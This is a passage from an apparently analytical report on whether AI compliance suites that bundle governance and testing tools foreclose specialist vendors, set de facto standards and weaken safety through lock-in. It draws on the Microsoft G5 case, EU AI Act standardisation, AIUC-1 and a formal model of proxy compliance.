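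Comparing vendors also takes effort, and a company with no compliance specialist can't easily tell a thorough testing firm from one that only markets itself well. If the company chooses one vendor for everything, it has fewer judgements to make, but a bad choice then affects everything it buys.

A single owner can also avoid a double mark-up. Suppose buyers use records and tests only as a pair, and the amounts they would pay for the pair are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If two monopolists each sell one part, each charges 1/3, because neither takes account of the sales the other loses when it raises its price. The pair then costs 2/3, and a third of buyers take it. One owner of both would charge 1/2 for the pair and sell to half the buyers. Buyers pay less, and total profit rises from 2/9 to 1/4. This benefit depends on the sellers of both parts having market power, so it would be small if many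 specialists already sold tests at close to cost.

These advantages give a vendor a reason to offer a package, but much less reason to refuse to sell the parts separately. A single owner could avoid the double mark-up by charging 1/4 for each part. The best defence of a refusal is probably that separate versions cost money to support, and that a records tool full of results from unfamiliar tests might produce misleading reports that customers would blame on the vendor.

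Some bundling is neither efficient nor exclusionary. Competition Policy International (2021) summarises an article by Waldman on Apple's App Store that considers three motives: efficiency, price discrimination (getting more money out of customers who value the products differently) and leveraging market power. In the worked example, a vendor with no rival could raise its profit from 0.5 to about 0.54 by selling only the bundle, at about 0.82. A vendor can therefore have a motive to bundle even when there is nobody to exclude, though Nalebuff considers the gains small.

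### Telling efficiency from foreclosure

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) usefully divides the problem into three questions. When it examined how Microsoft licenses its software to customers of rival cloud services, it asked whether Microsoft had the ability to foreclose rivals, whether it had the incentive, and whether competition had suffered. The CMA answered yes to all three, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025).

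For compliance suites, the most informative facts would be these:

- **The price of the parts.** If the governance tool alone costs far less than the package, customers can add a specialist's tests. If it costs nearly as much, they are paying for the suite's tests whether they use them or not.
- **Access for outside tools.** A suite that accepts a specialist's results as easily as its own is hard to describe as exclusionary. A vendor that removes a working connection after launching its own tests has some explaining to do.
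- **Side-by-side comparisons.** Customers who tried both tools and preferred the suite's are evidence of a better product. Customers who never looked at the specialist's tool could be saving on search costs or could feel that they had no choice.
- **What happens to rivals' costs and to later prices.** Carlton and Waldman agree with the economist Jean Tirole that tying mainly lowers welfare when rivals leave or face higher costs, and prices rise as a result. Lower prices that last for years after the specialists have gone would count in the vendor's favour.
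- **Internal plans.** A forecast of hours saved by integration suggests one motive, and a forecast of customers who won't be able to leave suggests another.

The share of customers that a specialist can no longer reach can be a misleading measure of harm to competition. Jacobson, writing about exclusive contracts, argues that what matters is whether a firm has gained or protected market power by weakening its competitors' ability to constrain it. A suite could take 60% of testing customers and still face strong competition for the rest, or take 20% and deprive its only serious challenger of the income it needed.

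### Microsoft's White House Offer

The best-documented case of a large vendor adding safety tools to a package customers already used comes from ordinary cybersecurity. In August 2021, after hackers had stolen data from US federal agencies, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised the government $150 million in technical services. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, later investigated what followed, which Microsoft staff called the White House Offer, and interviewed eight former employees who had been involved, most of them anonymously.

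Many federal workers had a Microsoft licence called G3, which included Windows and the Office programs. The G5 licence added advanced security tools and had a retail price nearly 60% higher. Salespeople had tried for years to get agencies to upgrade, but officials objected to paying more when other vendors already supplied some of the same protection. Under the offer, Microsoft gave agencies the G5 tools free for up to a year and sent consultants, also free, to install them and train staff.

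A temporary offer like this can change a customer's choice permanently, even if normal prices stay the same. In a made-up example, an agency pays 50 per worker for rival security tools, the G5 upgrade costs an extra 60, and moving in either direction costs 20. The agency keeps its old tools because moving would cost 80 instead of 50. Then Microsoft covers both the upgrade and the move, so the agency switches. When the offer ends a year later, staying costs 60 and going back costs 70, so the agency stays.

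The former employees described roughly this plan. A Microsoft vice president asked staff to forecast which Defense Department customers would be paying for G5 once the free period ended, according to three people who worked in sales. "It was explicit that this was the end game," said one former sales leader. An earlier offer helps show the role of installation. Before the White House Offer, Microsoft had given agencies a free one-year trial of a single security tool, and fewer of them took it up than the company had hoped. The later offer was bigger and carried the White House's name, so the consultants weren't the only reason it did better, but former salespeople considered them crucial.

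According to former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that took the offer, including all the military branches, began paying for G5 at renewal in 2022 and 2023. Salespeople also advised agencies to save money by dropping competing products, a tactic staff called the "take-out" strategy. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson who now works for Trellix, one of those competitors, said a typical upgrade could displace the work of half a dozen vendors or more. Executives from Trellix and another security company, Proofpoint, said their companies had lost federal business after the deals, though the investigation includes no figures for the losses.

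Cloud vendors need government authorisation before agencies can use their services, and some new competitors were partway through that process when the G5 deals went ahead. Several of them told ProPublica that opportunities to sell security tools had become scarce. This is fairly close to the worked example, because a firm has to pay a fixed cost to enter and the incumbent's bundle leaves it fewer customers from whom to recover that cost.

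Microsoft rejects this interpretation. Steve Faehl, who leads security for its federal business, said the company only wanted to meet an urgent government request, agencies were free to use other vendors, and nobody had guaranteed they would renew. He said customers kept the upgrades because they performed well, and that the licences replaced a patchwork of products that left security gaps. The Defense Department said it had tested several vendors' products but declined to name them. John Sherman, its chief information officer at the time, said the department chose the upgrade because "we knew it worked".

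This defence has some merit. The White House had wanted Microsoft's advanced security tools included in the government's existing licences, and agencies on G3 lacked features that might have alerted them to an intrusion. Dropping a duplicate product also saves public money if the remaining one is just as good. The argument about price is less convincing, because the officials who refused G5 for years had already compared the costs and preferred what they had. Settling the matter would require comparing how well agencies were protected, and how much they paid in total, before and after the switch. Without that comparison, the case is good evidence that a bundle can displace specialists and that insiders expected switching costs to keep customers from leaving, but much weaker evidence that the displaced products were better.

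The case also differs from strict tying because Microsoft never required agencies to buy its security tools in order to get Office. An agency could keep G3 and buy security tools elsewhere. Agencies adopted Microsoft's tools mainly because they came with a free year and free installation. An AI vendor could make the same kind of offer while still selling each product separately.

### Where the government inquiries stand

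The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law alongside the Justice Department, opened a broad inquiry into Microsoft in late 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that a key focus was the bundling of office and security software with cloud services. ProPublica reported that December that one of the FTC's interests was Entra ID, a Microsoft product that controls who may log in to other programs. The inquiry therefore overlaps with the White House Offer but covers far more.

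The inquiry continued after the change of administration. Fortune (2025) reported that about a third of the questions in the FTC's demand for information concerned Microsoft's AI business. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that in early 2026 the FTC sent similar demands to at least six of Microsoft's competitors, asking among other things about the bundling of AI, security and identity software into products such as Windows and Office. The inquiry was still open in June, according to a Network World article reposted on longform.social. The FTC is not known to have decided whether to bring a case, and such inquiries often end without one.

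Britain may act sooner. On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the regulator set rules for the company's conduct. Those rules could cover bundles and compatibility, according to *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026). The products under investigation include the security tools Entra, Intune and Defender, according to the law firm Macfarlanes, and the CMA is considering whether to include AI products such as Copilot. Microsoft responded that these are separate activities rather than one ecosystem, and that many organisations use different suppliers for each. The CMA must make a final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026).

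### Which AI vendors could do the same

Microsoft had a product that agencies could hardly do without, but an independent governance firm has nothing comparable. If it refused to sell its records tool without its tests, the screening company could buy a records tool from one of the firm's many competitors. For suites like these, premise 2 looks weak, and the efficiency explanation probably accounts for most of the bundling.

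The premise is more plausible for cloud companies, AI developers and large security platforms, whose customers may find it expensive to switch providers. If one of these companies included tests at no extra charge, customers might cancel their subscriptions with specialists, even if the company didn't intend to harm them.

Whether the specialists would then disappear depends on what it costs to stay in business. Promptfoo reached very many developers with only 23 staff, so a basic testing tool seems cheap enough to build that new ones would keep appearing even if bundles took most of the paying customers. Selling to banks or government agencies requires security approvals, a sales team and several months of waiting, so a bundle could more easily keep a specialist out of that part of the market. No AI testing firm is yet known to have closed, or abandoned a group of customers, because a suite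 made its product redundant.

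## How a tool's default settings become the accepted practice

Premise 3 is that a package's tests and thresholds become what buyers, auditors and regulators accept. This could be true even if specialist vendors do well, because a specialist might copy a popular package's thresholds to make its own reports look familiar.

### From "appropriate" to a green tick

Many people have to interpret the EU AI Act's word "appropriate" before it affects the CV-screening company's software. The table traces the robustness duty, using the layout test and its two-point margin.

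| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | High-risk systems must be appropriately robust | EU lawmakers |
| Reading | The vendor takes "robust" to cover changes in a CV's layout | The vendor's legal staff |
| Control | The library gains an item: "robustness tested and results kept" | The vendor's compliance writers |
| Test | The suite scores 200 CVs in two layouts each | The vendor's engineers |
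| Pass mark | In 95% of pairs, the two scores must be within two points | The vendor, unless the customer changes it |
| Dashboard | Robustness gets a green tick | The vendor's product designers |
| Audit | An auditor accepts the test report as evidence | The auditor |
| Questionnaire | An employer asks every supplier for a similar report | The employer's purchasing department |
| Regulator's view | Officials treat the test as normal practice | A national authority |

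The vendor can alter the duty slightly by paraphrasing it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies. *Art. 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an entry in myctrl.tools' online control library, omits "as possible", so the duty sounds absolute. The entry also gives a deadline of 2 August 2026, which EU lawmakers have since moved to December 2027 for hiring tools. A company that trusted that date would only have prepared early, but a mistake in a pass mark could do more harm and would be harder to spot.

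Turning the duty into controls involves a bigger choice. Fraunhofer FOKUS lists yes/no items for Article 15 and others that need judgement, such as whether the accuracy thresholds suit the system's intended use and whether the robustness tests cover all relevant scenarios. Software can answer the yes/no items automatically, but for the others it can only prompt a person and record the answer. A ten-person company may have nobody who knows the answer.

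The pass mark matters most. Suppose the scores differ by more than two points in 9 of the 200 pairs. With a two-point margin, 95.5% of pairs are within the margin and the software passes. With a one-point margin, perhaps 30 pairs would fall outside it, leaving 85% within it, and the same software would fail.

The effect of a two-point difference depends on the number of applicants. If 200 applicants have scores spread evenly between 40 and 90, there are four applicants for every point, so losing two points moves an applicant down about eight places. An applicant who should have come fifth would come thirteenth and miss a shortlist of ten. With only 20 applicants, losing two points would move an applicant down less than one place. The right margin therefore depends on how the employer uses the ranking, which the vendor doesn't know when it sets the default.

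An auditor could object to the margin, but has little reason to. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that the Act relies on voluntary standards and conformity assessments rather than making public authorities evaluate and authorise high-risk systems. For hiring tools, the provider may do the assessment itself, and an outside auditor is mostly there because customers want one. Checking that the company ran the test might take an hour, while challenging the margin would require forming an independent view of how hiring works and probably arguing with the client.

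The employer's questionnaire extends the default to companies that never bought the suite. If a large employer asks every supplier for a layout test with a two-point margin, the screening company's competitors have to produce one too.

The last step involves the regulator. Article 8 of the Act requires providers to take account of "the generally acknowledged state of the art", so common practice has some legal weight, and an official deciding whether two points is appropriate will naturally look at what similar companies do. This step is a forecast, because the duty doesn't yet apply to hiring tools and no authority has had to make that decision. The earlier steps are plausible business behaviour, but no known study has traced a threshold through the whole process or counted how many customers change their suite's pass marks.

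### Why researchers expect defaults to stick

*Technologies of Compliance* (2010), by the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, described the early steps of this process long before anyone sold AI compliance suites. According to Caroline Bradley's review in Jotwell, the article argues that programmers who write compliance software effectively decide how to interpret the law. Regulators may choose a broad principle on purpose, and the software then turns it into a fixed rule. Managers may not fully understand that rule, and "private third-parties invisible to regulators" make the choices behind it.

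Bamberger's main example was the risk-management software that banks used before the 2008 financial crisis. His legal argument is built around one industry, so it shows that software can change what a law means in practice, but not how often this happens. Banks also had their own reasons to like models that made them look safe.

There is more systematic evidence about the last step, when a public authority decides what to accept. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 US federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Many employers had adopted grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, and over time judges became more likely to infer from the mere existence of such procedures that an employer hadn't discriminated. They deferred most when the plaintiff had little power and when the case depended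 on something nobody could observe directly. Both conditions would probably apply to an applicant who suspects that a ranking tool marked down their CV for its layout. Using the same data, Krieger, Best and Edelman found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the procedures uncritically.

This study is the best evidence for premise 3 because it covers real decisions over 35 years. However, employers with good procedures may have won in court partly because they discriminated less. More importantly for bundling, those practices became accepted without any one vendor supplying them. The study therefore supports the idea that common practice can change what the law accepts, but it provides little evidence about whether a software vendor would set that practice.

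*Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's later book, argues that managers' versions of legal duties aren't always harmful. A layout test with a doubtful margin may well be better for applicants than no layout test.

A practice can also spread before any court or regulator has considered it. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field grow alike for three reasons. They yield to pressure from others they depend on, they copy apparently successful organisations when they're unsure what to do, and they hire professionals with similar training. All three could affect the screening company if an employer demands a layout test, it sees a larger competitor using a particular suite, and its consultant has set up that suite for a dozen other clients. The article is mostly theory, illustrated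 with earlier research, and similar behaviour isn't enough to confirm the theory, since companies might all use the same test because it's good.

The uncertainty that leads to copying seems to exist in AI governance. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) report in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that companies are unsure which frameworks and standards to follow and which firms to hire to check their compliance. They refer to a collection of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI. To a company facing that many options, a suite vendor's short list of defaults probably looks very attractive.

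Once a default has spread, it may be hard to replace. The economist Brian Arthur published a model of this in 1989. In a version adapted to compliance tools, companies choose one at a time between a layout test with a two-point margin and a stricter one with a one-point margin. Each company is equally likely to prefer either test, and its favourite is worth 10 more to it than the other. Every earlier user of a test adds 1 to that test's value, because more auditors and employers recognise it.

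Until one test is 11 users ahead, the lead moves up or down by one at random with each new company. After that, even companies that prefer the other test will choose the leader, so the lead can only grow. It takes 121 companies on average to reach that point, and either test can win. But if a suite includes the lenient two-point test as its default and its first 11 customers leave the setting alone, that test has already won without anyone comparing the two.

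That result requires the benefit of a test's popularity to keep growing as more companies use it. If users beyond the fifth added no benefit, companies that prefer the stricter test would keep choosing it and both tests would survive. An auditor can probably learn to read a second kind of layout test in an afternoon, so popularity may matter less for single tests than for whole report formats.

The historical evidence is disputed too. Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY keyboard survived because typists had learned it and offices bought machines that matched their training. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that claims of a better rival keyboard rested on poor evidence. Early choices clearly can persist, but it's harder to show that people would have been better off with something else.

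### AIUC-1, a private standard inside a suite

In 2025, the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. We can use it to examine who writes, certifies and distributes a standard.

Accounts differ on who wrote the AIUC-1 standard. Fieldguide (2026), a company that sells AI software to auditors, announced its own AIUC-1 certification and named the law firm Orrick, Stanford, MIT, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE as partners in developing the standard. Schellman, the first firm to audit companies against it, credits a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a guide to software quality, describes the standard as a commercial initiative driven by one small company. These accounts are compatible if many people gave advice and AIUC made the final decisions. The final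 decisions matter most for premise 3, because whoever makes them can tighten or loosen a requirement.

The standard has more than 50 controls on security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. According to ElevenLabs, a certified company, outside testers must try to break the agent with prompt injections and similar attacks. The company must also document the risks it has considered and test the agent before deployment. The Cloud Security Alliance adds tests for made-up answers and unauthorised tool use. So the standard covers behaviour as well as paperwork, but it is general. An agent that screens CVs could probably meet all these requirements and still give the same CV two different scores.

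At least seven firms certify companies. Besides Schellman, Sensiba lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind, and has provisional accreditation itself. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes an audit of the customer's governance, policies and processes, which BSI carries out as part of the certification. A customer can therefore choose among auditors, but all seven work from the same text, so changing auditor won't remove a requirement the customer considers pointless or add one that is missing.

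Credo AI's platform already offered a control library and "policy packs", ready-made sets of requirements for particular laws and standards, when the company added AIUC-1 in September 2026. An ordinary policy pack gives customers Credo AI's reading of a law. AIUC, a separate organisation, decides the requirements in AIUC-1, while Credo AI puts them in its own format and decides whether to offer the standard and how prominently.

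This partly supports premise 3, since a package is spreading a particular set of tests. It also weakens the inference from that premise to the conclusion that suite suppliers decide what is adequate. Policy packs could spread in the same way. If a larger vendor licensed a smaller one's packs, customers of both would follow the same interpretation of the law, and counting vendors would overstate the number of independent interpretations.

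AIUC's incentives are mixed. It gets more business when it certifies more companies, which favours requirements that companies can meet. But it is also in insurance, and an insurer loses money if it certifies agents that then cause damage. AIUC has also responded to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally. It asked for "illustrative, non-prescriptive examples" of the evidence expected when an AI system warrants closer independent review. Answering a public consultation is normal, but it's also one way for a private standard's ideas to reach officials before they have settled on their own.

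There are no known figures on how many employers or other buyers require AIUC-1. Until a fair number do, it is only a possible de facto standard.

### What developers of AI agents document

If buyers had come to accept compliance credentials as evidence of safety, we would expect companies to publish more credentials than test results, and there is some evidence that they do. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They found references to an AI safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for 15 of the agents and no safety framework documentation for 10.

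Compliance standards were more common, with at least one documented for 25 of the 30 agents. The typical ones were SOC 2, an accountant's report on a company's security controls, and ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. But 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders.

For example, HubSpot documents several compliance credentials for its Breeze agents, which automate office tasks. It also names the firm that tested the product's defences against hackers, but the index records no methodology or results for that test. More generally, Staufer and colleagues found that companies selling agents to businesses define safety mainly through compliance and data security.

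Premise 3 would lead one to expect this pattern, but other explanations fit just as well. Business customers have asked for SOC 2 reports for years, so the pattern may be a habit carried over from ordinary software. It also has no obvious connection to suites, because the index doesn't record which compliance tools the developers used, and the standards came from accounting and standards bodies. The index is also a snapshot, so it can't show whether credentials are replacing test results or whether those results never existed.

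Another problem with counting what companies publish is that a company with thorough private tests and a secretive legal department would look the same as one with no tests. Staufer and colleagues used public information and ran no tests of their own. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers made substantive comments.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other documents on AI governance in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that once regulators accept an easy form of evidence, later rules will probably accept it too, though they present this as a reasonable expectation and don't claim to have proved a cause. They worry mainly about claims that no amount of ordinary testing can confirm, such as "this model has no hidden objectives". They consider tests of behaviour adequate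 for bias and specified robustness. On that view, a layout test is the right sort of evidence, and the remaining question is who specifies the margin.

### Whether public bodies already make the important choices

The main objection to premise 3 is that public and formal standards bodies write the frameworks, and vendors only implement them. In accounting, for example, public rules limit what software can treat as a correct answer, and AI standards might do the same.

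European harmonised standards that the Commission has accepted are the best test of this because complying with them, unlike complying with AIUC-1, earns the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, each one also comes with an annex that maps legal requirements to its clauses. A suite's control library does the same mapping, so an official version leaves the vendor less room for its own interpretation.

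The first of them, EN 18286, took legal effect three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it, according to Digital Policy Alert. The objection is therefore largely right about the quality management system that Article 17 requires. A vendor that invented its own quality management system would be offering customers something worse than the official version.

The standard on accuracy, though, is far behind. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project record from the German standards body, work on a separate accuracy standard began on 4 August 2026, two days after the high-risk rules were originally supposed to apply. The committee may have earlier work to build on. Another DIN record lists a draft dated January 2027 with "Accuracy and robustness" in its title but a description about transparency, which suggests that the committee moved accuracy out of an older document. Most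 of the other standards are also late, having missed August 2026, the latest deadline the Council of the EU gives.

The accuracy standard could still arrive before the rules apply to hiring tools on 2 December 2027, but there isn't much time. EN 18286 took about eleven months to go from the start of public comment to legal effect. At that pace, a draft on accuracy would have to go out for comment by around January 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a standard skip its final vote if the public comment stage goes well. Comments from that stage then have to wait for the next edition, so the first edition may contain problems that commenters have already pointed out.

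Meanwhile, companies have to prepare. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the deadlines, partly blames delayed standards for a heavier compliance burden than expected. A suite vendor with a ready-made test has a clear opportunity to sell it to these companies.

Even a finished standard might not settle whether a two-point margin is acceptable. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy document as containing terms, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". Such a document could require a company to choose a margin, justify it and test against it. It could hardly include a figure for CV layouts, since it also has to cover exam marking and border control. The requirement to justify a margin would still constrain companies if auditors read the justifications. If auditors only checked that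 a justification existed, vendors would soon supply a stock one with the default margin.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, leaves even more to the organisation, which sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, decides which of the listed controls apply, and explains why it left out the others. One company could hold the certificate with a one-point margin and another with a ten-point margin, if each had followed its own process. The standard is deliberately flexible because it has to suit hospitals as well as toy makers, but this means an employer can't tell from the certificate whether the margin is any good.

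The objection is therefore strong for processes but weak for specific tests and pass marks. Public and formal bodies decide that a company must test, keep records and justify its choices. They have mostly not decided which test to use or what the pass mark should be, so a suite's defaults have the least competition there.

Regulators can step in. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so an official robustness test could appear outside the standards process. National authorities must also set up regulatory sandboxes, where developers try out systems under supervision. An official who saw a two-point margin in a sandbox could question it before it became common. Ahern doubts that sandboxes will attract many companies, partly because taking part is voluntary and doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

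The committee that drafts the European standards could also end up adopting a vendor's default. Its industry experts join through their national standards bodies, and Commission officials attend its meetings but don't write the text. When the experts discuss what counts as a reasonable margin, some will presumably describe what their own companies already use.

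## Whether dependence on one supplier weakens safety work

Premise 4 concerns the CV-screening company after it has used a suite for a few years. Leaving would then be expensive, so the vendor could let a test go out of date or loosen a threshold and still keep the customer. Economists have a well-developed theory of how switching costs affect prices. The effect of switching costs on safety has received less attention, but *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models it mathematically.

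### What a vendor can do with a captive customer

Suppose a suite costs $10,000 a year, a rival sells an equally good one at the same price, and moving the tests, logs and approvals would cost the screening company $6,000. If the company only looks a year ahead, the vendor can charge nearly $16,000 at renewal. The vendor could instead keep the price the same and spend less on the product, as long as the company doesn't think the lost quality is worth more than $6,000.

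Burnat and Davidson build on two older results. Paul Klemperer (1995) explained how switching costs give firms market power over customers who have already bought. Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro (1988) described an "invest then harvest" pattern, in which vendors compete hard for new customers and make the money back later. In the example, a vendor that expects an extra $6,000 at renewal could offer $6,000 off the first year. The company would then pay $20,000 over two years, the same amount it would pay if it could switch freely.

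Switching costs therefore don't have to make customers poorer. Safety is different, because the customers get the discount while other people suffer the damage. If the vendor "harvests" by neglecting the layout test, the main losers are applicants with unusual CVs.

The company might not notice the neglect either. It would then stay even if switching were easy, so customers who keep using bad tests aren't necessarily locked in. A supplier can also force customers to move when they would rather stay, as OpenAI did when it closed Evals.

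### The vendor, the deployer and the regulator

Burnat and Davidson's model has a vendor that supplies an AI system and a deployer that uses the system in its own work. For example, the screening company (the deployer) might build its ranking software on a language model from a large AI developer (the vendor), and that language model might underrate CVs with two columns. The regulator makes no choices and appears only as a fixed set of penalties and audits.

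Events happen in this order:

1. The vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit, t, and how much work to put into reducing harm, e.
2. The deployer sees both choices and decides whether to adopt the system. If it does, it also chooses how closely to monitor it, m. Integrating the system creates a switching cost, s.
3. Harm either happens or doesn't. If it does, and there is usable evidence, the vendor faces a penalty and the deployer can recover part of its loss.

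| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| t | Auditability, which buyers can see | 0.2, the minimum buyers accept |
| e | Mitigation, the work that actually reduces harm | The vendor chooses |
| m | The deployer's monitoring | The deployer chooses |
| θ | Probability of harm without mitigation | 0.6 |
| s | Switching cost | 9 or 1 |
| κ | The deployer's exposure to harm | 1 |
| δ | Share of the loss the deployer could recover, given evidence, if switching were free | 1 |
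| α, β | How strongly auditability and monitoring produce evidence | 1 and 1 |
| k_e, k_m | How steeply the costs of mitigation and monitoring rise | 1 and 1 |
| λF | Scale of the penalty when there is evidence | 1 |
| Δ | Extra exposure from independent audits | 0 or 1 |

Mitigation reduces the probability of harm to θ − e. Auditability and monitoring both raise the probability of evidence, p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm), with diminishing returns.

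The deployer monitors up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it gains:

k_m × m = κ(θ − e) × [δ / (1 + s)] × β × exp(−αt − βm)

The left side is the cost of slightly more monitoring. The right side is the extra compensation the deployer can expect from the evidence.

The vendor's choice of mitigation is:

e = (λF / k_e) × [H + Δ], where H = 1 − exp(−αt − βm) / (1 + βm)

If this gives more than θ, the vendor stops at θ because no harm is left to prevent. H is somewhat larger than p, the probability of evidence, because mitigation makes harm less likely and also gives the deployer less reason to monitor, so any remaining harm is less likely to lead to a penalty for the vendor.

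### Why the vendor does only the visible part

In the model, buyers adopt any system that meets the minimum level of auditability and reject any that falls below it. The vendor stops exactly at the minimum because going above it would cost more, win no extra customers, and make it easier for others to prove that its system caused harm. The deployer would monitor a little less if the system were easier to audit, but the total amount of evidence would still rise.

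Mitigation is harder to see, and the vendor does only as much as the threat of penalties makes worthwhile. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance, meaning that the vendor meets the visible requirement but reduces harm less than would be best for society.

Switching costs make this worse. Evidence is useful to the screening company only if the company can act on it, such as by demanding a refund or credibly threatening to leave. The model represents this by dividing the recoverable share of the loss, δ, by 1 + s. At s = 9, the company can recover only a tenth of what it could if switching were free, so it has less reason to pay for monitoring. Less monitoring produces less evidence, so the vendor expects fewer penalties and spends less on mitigation.

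A more harmful system gives the deployer more to look for. In the equations, this reduces the effect of switching costs but never reverses it.

### How much lock-in matters in the example

The example starts with a 0.6 probability of harm, and society does best if the vendor removes all of that risk. The first three rows of the table below are Burnat and Davidson's results. The other three come from applying their equations to new cases.

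| Situation | s | k_m | Δ | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Portability and strong audits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| High lock-in and weak audits | 9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| High lock-in, monitoring ten times cheaper | 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
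| The same, but monitoring half as revealing (β = 0.5) | 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

In the first row, monitoring is 0.03, so H is 1 − 0.795/1.03, or about 0.23. Mitigation equals H because the penalty and the cost coefficient are both 1.

Portability cuts expected harm by about 27%, but most of the harm remains. Expected harm would be about 0.21 if switching were free and about 0.42 if it were impossible, so lock-in can double the harm in this example. The vendor also does too little because much of the harm never produces evidence.

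Independent audits work better in the model because the vendor can't weaken them by making its system hard to inspect. An audit exposure of 1 is more than enough to eliminate the harm. About 0.42 would do, at any switching cost, since the vendor needs a total exposure of 0.6 to mitigate fully and the minimum auditability already supplies 0.18. (Exposure is an index of how much enforcement the vendor faces, so it can exceed 1, unlike a probability.)

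Two other policies add directly to the vendor's incentive. One is a duty to report incidents, which works only to the extent that usable reports reach a regulator that acts on them. The EU AI Act's rules on serious incidents could strengthen the incentive in this way. The other is liability for the harm itself, whether or not anyone collected evidence through monitoring. Europe's revised product liability rules are a partial example. They cover software and don't require proof of fault, but a claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link.

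### When a suite could offset its own lock-in

Burnat and Davidson don't analyse compliance suites, but in their equations the cost of monitoring, k_m, and the switching cost, s, affect the outcome only through the product k_m(1 + s). A suite would therefore weaken mitigation only if it raised this product, and a suite that makes customers more dependent could still lower it by making monitoring much cheaper.

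Suppose the screening company needs ten hours to review a week of rankings with separate tools and exported spreadsheets, but one hour with a suite. With separate tools, s is 1 and k_m is 1, so the product (1 + s)k_m is 2. With the suite, s is 9 but k_m is 0.1, so the product is 1. Mitigation rises from 0.33 to 0.39 and harm falls from 0.27 to 0.21, the same result as if the company had kept its old tools and could switch for free. The company breaks even if the suite cuts review time to two hours, a fifth of the original. If the suite only halved review time, the product would be 5 and the company would be worse off.

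A tenfold saving might be realistic for a company that currently copies logs by hand, but unrealistic for one with good scripts. There are no known measurements of k_m or s for real suites.

The argument also assumes that an hour of monitoring reveals as much as before. A supplier could offer a fast, pleasant dashboard that shows blocked requests and server errors but cannot compare scores across layouts. In the equations, this lowers β, and the outcome depends on β² divided by k_m(1 + s). Halving β therefore has the same effect as quadrupling k_m. In the last row of the table, harm rises to 0.32, which is worse than with separate tools. Cutting β by about two-thirds would cancel the benefit of reducing k_m to a tenth of its original value.

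### Which suppliers the model fits

The vendor in the model supplies the AI and pays a penalty when evidence shows that its system caused harm. If it also sells the monitoring tool, it has a reason to make that tool less revealing. AI developers and cloud companies that sell monitoring with their AI systems fit this description fairly well, though there is no known evidence that any of them has deliberately weakened a tool.

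If a language model underrates two-column CVs, an independent suite vendor probably gains by finding the fault, because it didn't build the model and finding faults gives customers a reason to keep paying. A suite that works with several AI developers' models could even reduce dependence on any one developer, since a customer could run the same layout test on two models and compare the results. For these vendors, the s in the equations does not represent lock-in to the suite.

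Independent vendors can neglect their tests too. The EU AI Act puts its duties on the company that provides the hiring tool, not on the vendor that sold it compliance software, so a suite vendor may have little to fear from a regulator if its layout test is poor. A model of the suite vendor's incentives would therefore need to replace the penalty with the vendor's reputation and its contracts with customers.

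The model has other limits. It has only one vendor, so no rival can offer to pay the screening company's moving costs. It is static, so it leaves out reputation and the "invest then harvest" pattern. The switching cost is an assumption, so the model can't explain why some products are harder to leave than others. Burnat and Davidson describe the example as illustrative and didn't fit the numbers to data, so the fall in harm from 0.37 to 0.27 is evidence about the direction of the effect but not its size.

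Two more of the model's assumptions matter a lot for suites. First, the deployer can see how much mitigation the vendor has done but decides whether to adopt based only on auditability. A large employer that insisted on running its own tests before buying would reward mitigation directly and make proxy compliance less profitable. Second, monitoring only produces evidence. A real monitor can also block a harmful output before it reaches anybody, so the model probably understates the benefit of making monitoring cheap.

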